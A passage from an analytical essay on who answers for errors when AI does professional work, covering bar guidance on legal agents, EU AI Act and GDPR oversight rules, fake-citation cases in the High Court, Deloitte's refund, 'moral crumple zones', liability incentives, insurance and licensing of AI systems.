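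Meyers, who runs the law firm Akerman, and Adler, its director of AI governance, argue that the rules cover "the tool, not the workflow". When an agent takes in a matter and chooses its own next steps, a lawyer has to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of a single answer.

An agent that receives a customer's contract may first decide which playbook applies. If it wrongly picks the one for small customers, which tolerates weaker terms, all its later edits will follow that playbook. A lawyer who checks the redline against that playbook will find nothing wrong. Thomson Reuters' *Agentic AI in legal settings* uses the term "accountability diffusion" for the related problem that, after a chain of automated decisions, it becomes hard to tell where human judgement ended.

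The gap Meyers and Adler found is mostly a lack of detail. Rule 5.3 already makes managers responsible for measures across the whole firm and does not limit those measures to single answers, but it gives a managing partner little guidance on which steps in an agent's work someone has to check.

Bar associations have started to supply some of that detail. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. They include one guideline on supervising automated systems and another on AI that can take actions. A New York City bar committee wants a national AI framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

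The Florida Bar is considering an opinion that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). Under the proposal, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI. A committee is due to vote on it in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

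A ban on negotiating is easy to understand, but it treats a $500 claim like a $5 million one. Rafael Patron, an AI specialist writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), would instead sort work by how serious an error would be. A supervisor would check a covering letter against the file, much as she checks a junior's draft, and look most closely at work in which AI has shaped the legal reasoning, such as a note that determines whether a client sues.

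In England and Wales, the SRA examined Garfield's plans before letting it open. The SRA's *In the news* reports that the regulator sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and hallucinations. Garthwaite's *What the first AI law firm tells other practices about compliance* says that, as conditions of its authorisation, Garfield cannot propose case law and must get the client's approval at each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm.

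Under these conditions, someone can be disciplined for Garfield's errors and clients can be compensated. When the SRA authorised the firm, Young announced that he planned to move to checking a sample of letters, so the conditions evidently don't require a solicitor to read every letter indefinitely. But Patron notes that under a warning notice the SRA published in August 2026, relying on an AI's output is not a suitable defence for a solicitor.

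### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

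The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't generally require a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop may be enough. An ordinary tool for reviewing sales contracts probably won't count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can rely on exceptions, including explicit consent, but it must then usually let the person contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

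The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human who does very little. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that most AI deployments probably fall outside the rule because a person has some part in them. But European regulators expect the person's involvement to be meaningful, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. So a lender that has a clerk confirm every score may still be breaking the law.

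Some US states have a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

The advantage of these laws is that they let insurers approve care automatically and require slow human review only for denials, where it protects the patient. A wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

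But requiring a doctor to make the decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor will think about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, doctors signed the denials without meaningfully reviewing them. To ensure that doctors actually review claims, a state would have to check how long they spend on each one and how often patients win on appeal.

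### Fake citations in the High Court

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two cases in which lawyers gave judges false citations. In one, a trainee barrister represented a man who wanted emergency housing from a London council. Her written argument cited five cases that don't exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

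Nobody on the man's side had checked the citations. The law centre, an overstretched charity, had hired the barrister and relied on barristers to get their citations right. When the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the cases, the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never received them. It then sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

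The barrister denied using AI, and the court never established that she had. In the judges' view, she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and because the people who trained and supervised her might also have failed.

She and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000, and the court referred both her and the solicitor who ran the centre to their regulators. He has since told his staff to check every citation that a barrister gives them.

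The other case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client had done the legal research himself, using AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that don't exist, and many of the others didn't support the point or contain the words quoted. One fake decision bore the name of the judge who was dealing with the application. A barrister had seen the papers and advised against the application, but he hadn't pointed out the fakes. The solicitor reported himself to the SRA and withdrew from litigation, and the judge left costs to be decided later.

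The client had two lawyers, and neither caught the false citations, which anyone could have looked up. The High Court concluded that more guidance wouldn't be enough. It called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had. This scrutiny of managers may be the most useful change, because they decide how much time and training a reviewer gets.

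A paralegal at the law centre was also nearly blamed wrongly, because on paper she had written the "cosmetic errors" email. Once the judges saw internal emails and notes of phone calls, they found that she had done what her supervisor told her and wasn't at fault in any way. They never learned where the fake cases came from, and the barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice.

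Some lawyers have faced more serious consequences than losing £2,000. In September 2026, a tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations while defending himself in a disciplinary case (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*).

### Deloitte's refund

No regulator can strike off management consultants, so their clients depend more on the firm to answer for errors. In 2025, Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the government published the report in July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to research that doesn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

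Deloitte and the department missed errors that an outside reader found. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, or a little over a fifth of the total. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte refunded part of the price, an amount that had little to do with any harm the errors might have caused. If the report's conclusions didn't depend on the false references, a partial refund may be fair. But a client pays for such a report partly because it can't judge the conclusions itself, and invented evidence gives it reason to doubt them. The refund also didn't explain the failure, and the public never learned which partner, if any, had read the references before signing off the report.

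### When the reviewer absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's errors despite having little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

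In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators found that it had overseen its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do poorly.

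A law firm could do the same to a lawyer by giving her five minutes to approve a 15-page contract. If the unlimited liability clause gets through, the firm can point to her signature. She could refuse to sign, but a junior lawyer with 20 contracts waiting may not feel free to.

Wilson and colleagues call the public side of this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company mentions a "human in the loop" to make its system sound safe, without explaining what the person does or whether it helps. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. A proposed EU directive on AI liability gave companies a similar incentive, because it left out systems in which a person played a role. The EU has since withdrawn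 the proposal.

They also object to the word "loop". It comes from engineering, where an operator receives information from a machine's sensors and sends instructions back to it. When a clerk approves an AI's loan decision, nothing has to return to the AI, so the word suggests more control than the clerk has. This is a fair point about many systems, but Crosby's lawyers, for example, send corrections back to the people who write the agents' instructions.

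*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how common the practice is. It is still useful to clients, who can ask a firm what its reviewer can change and what evidence shows that she improves the results. If the firm can't answer, the client is paying for little more than the reviewer's name.

### Does personal liability make people check?

The best reply to Elish is that people are more careful when they have something to lose. If no individual could get into trouble, lawyers might check even less. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-reliance on the aid than those who didn't. The experiment was short and its subjects were students,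 but the result fits common sense.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking a contract properly costs a lawyer $40 of her time and would reveal any error. The AI is wrong in 2% of contracts, and one in ten of the errors she misses gets traced to her. If each traced error costs her $5,000, skipping the check costs her only $10 per contract on average, so she won't check out of fear alone. If each costs her $50,000, perhaps because she loses her job, skipping the check costs her $100 on average, and she has good reason to read the contract.

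But if the AI improves until only 0.2% of contracts are wrong, the average cost of skipping the check falls back to $10. The penalty would have to rise again to keep the reviewer reading, and at some point it would ruin people for rare mistakes that many of their colleagues also make. Raising the chance of getting caught also increases the average cost of skipping the check, and it is fairer. A firm can do this by planting errors in drafts, which can expose a careless reviewer before any client suffers.

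Liability can also push a reviewer towards the wrong answer. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if no AI was involved. A radiologist who knows this may go along with an AI's warning even when she is fairly sure it's wrong, and order a scan the patient doesn't need.

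Personal liability probably makes people check, provided they have the time, information and authority to do it well. Where they don't, it mostly determines who bears the consequences of an error. It would make sense to hold reviewers responsible for reading carelessly, and their managers responsible if the schedule made careful reading impossible.

### Other ways to answer for errors

Holding the firm liable for errors puts the cost on the party that can do most to prevent them, because the firm chooses the AI, sets its limits and decides how much time each review gets. This works badly if the firm is too small to pay or its contract with the client caps its liability. A firm that does pay may try to recover the money from the AI's developer, but the developer's terms may rule that out.

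A new EU directive on product liability will help some people claim compensation directly from developers, because it treats software as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to injuries and damaged property but not to purely financial losses, so it could help a patient harmed by a wrong dose but not a company that lost money on a bad contract.

Insurance protects clients when a firm can't pay, and insurers can charge more to firms that don't measure their errors. But AI makes losses harder to spread, because a wrong deadline rule in Garfield's software could affect all its clients at once, whereas a tired solicitor may miss one client's deadline. If 1,000 clients each lost a claim worth £5,000, the total would be £5 million. English firms that are companies generally need cover of at least £3 million per claim. If the insurer could treat all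 the losses as one claim, that minimum would leave clients £2 million short.

Some insurers are also reluctant to cover AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an AI exclusion that applies to professional liability policies. Garthwaite sensibly advises law firms to check that their own policies cover work done with AI. Armilla, by contrast, sells cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI performs worse than expected, which requires someone to measure its initial performance. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, has bought malpractice insurance for its AI.

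**Audit records** make the other remedies fairer, though they don't compensate anyone. They should show which version of the AI wrote a draft, what the reviewer saw, how long she spent and what she changed. Internal emails cleared the paralegal in the housing case, and a log showing that a lawyer had five minutes per contract could clear her too. Because the log would also be evidence against the firm, regulators may have to require it.

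Records matter most where no lawyer has read the work. Thomas reports that Sönke Lund, the lawyer who questioned whether LawFairy's rules could recognise every exception, also doubts that complaints systems are ready for disputes in which "no individual lawyer exercised judgement". A client can ask a solicitor to explain her reasoning, but may have nobody to ask when the work comes from LawFairy's rule-based system.

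Compensation may be the easier part of this problem. LawFairy is a regulated firm, so its clients can sue it or complain to the Legal Ombudsman, as they could with any other. A court could compare its advice with what a competent solicitor would have given, or examine how carefully people built and tested the system.

An explanation is harder to get. Lund says that LawFairy's approach offers traceability that human practitioners can't guarantee, and a log could show exactly which rule the system applied. For the father who earns too little for a visa and has a seriously ill child in Britain, the log would show that the system applied the salary rule correctly, but not that nobody had thought to ask about the child. Someone who knows immigration law would have to look at his case afresh to discover that, so a firm that stops having people routinely approve results should still offer a review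 by a qualified person to any client who disputes one.

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much doctors add to AI, but they and Alon Bergman have proposed licensing clinical AI that works autonomously. Meyers and Adler point out that an agent has "no license to lose". If the agent had one, a regulator could suspend the system instead of holding responsible a doctor who had barely seen the case.

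Suspending an AI, unlike suspending a doctor, would stop the same mistake everywhere at once, but every patient who relied on the system would lose it the same day. A regulator might hesitate to do that after a single death, much as it might hesitate to close a large hospital. It could make the threat of suspension more credible by suspending the AI only for the affected drugs or patients, and by requiring the company to keep enough doctors available to take over.

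The threat of losing a licence also deters only the company, not the software, because the company loses revenue if its AI loses the licence. For the threat to work, the company must have more to lose from a suspension than it gains by cutting corners. A licence doesn't compensate an injured patient, so a regulator would have to make insurance a condition of it, as the SRA does for law firms.
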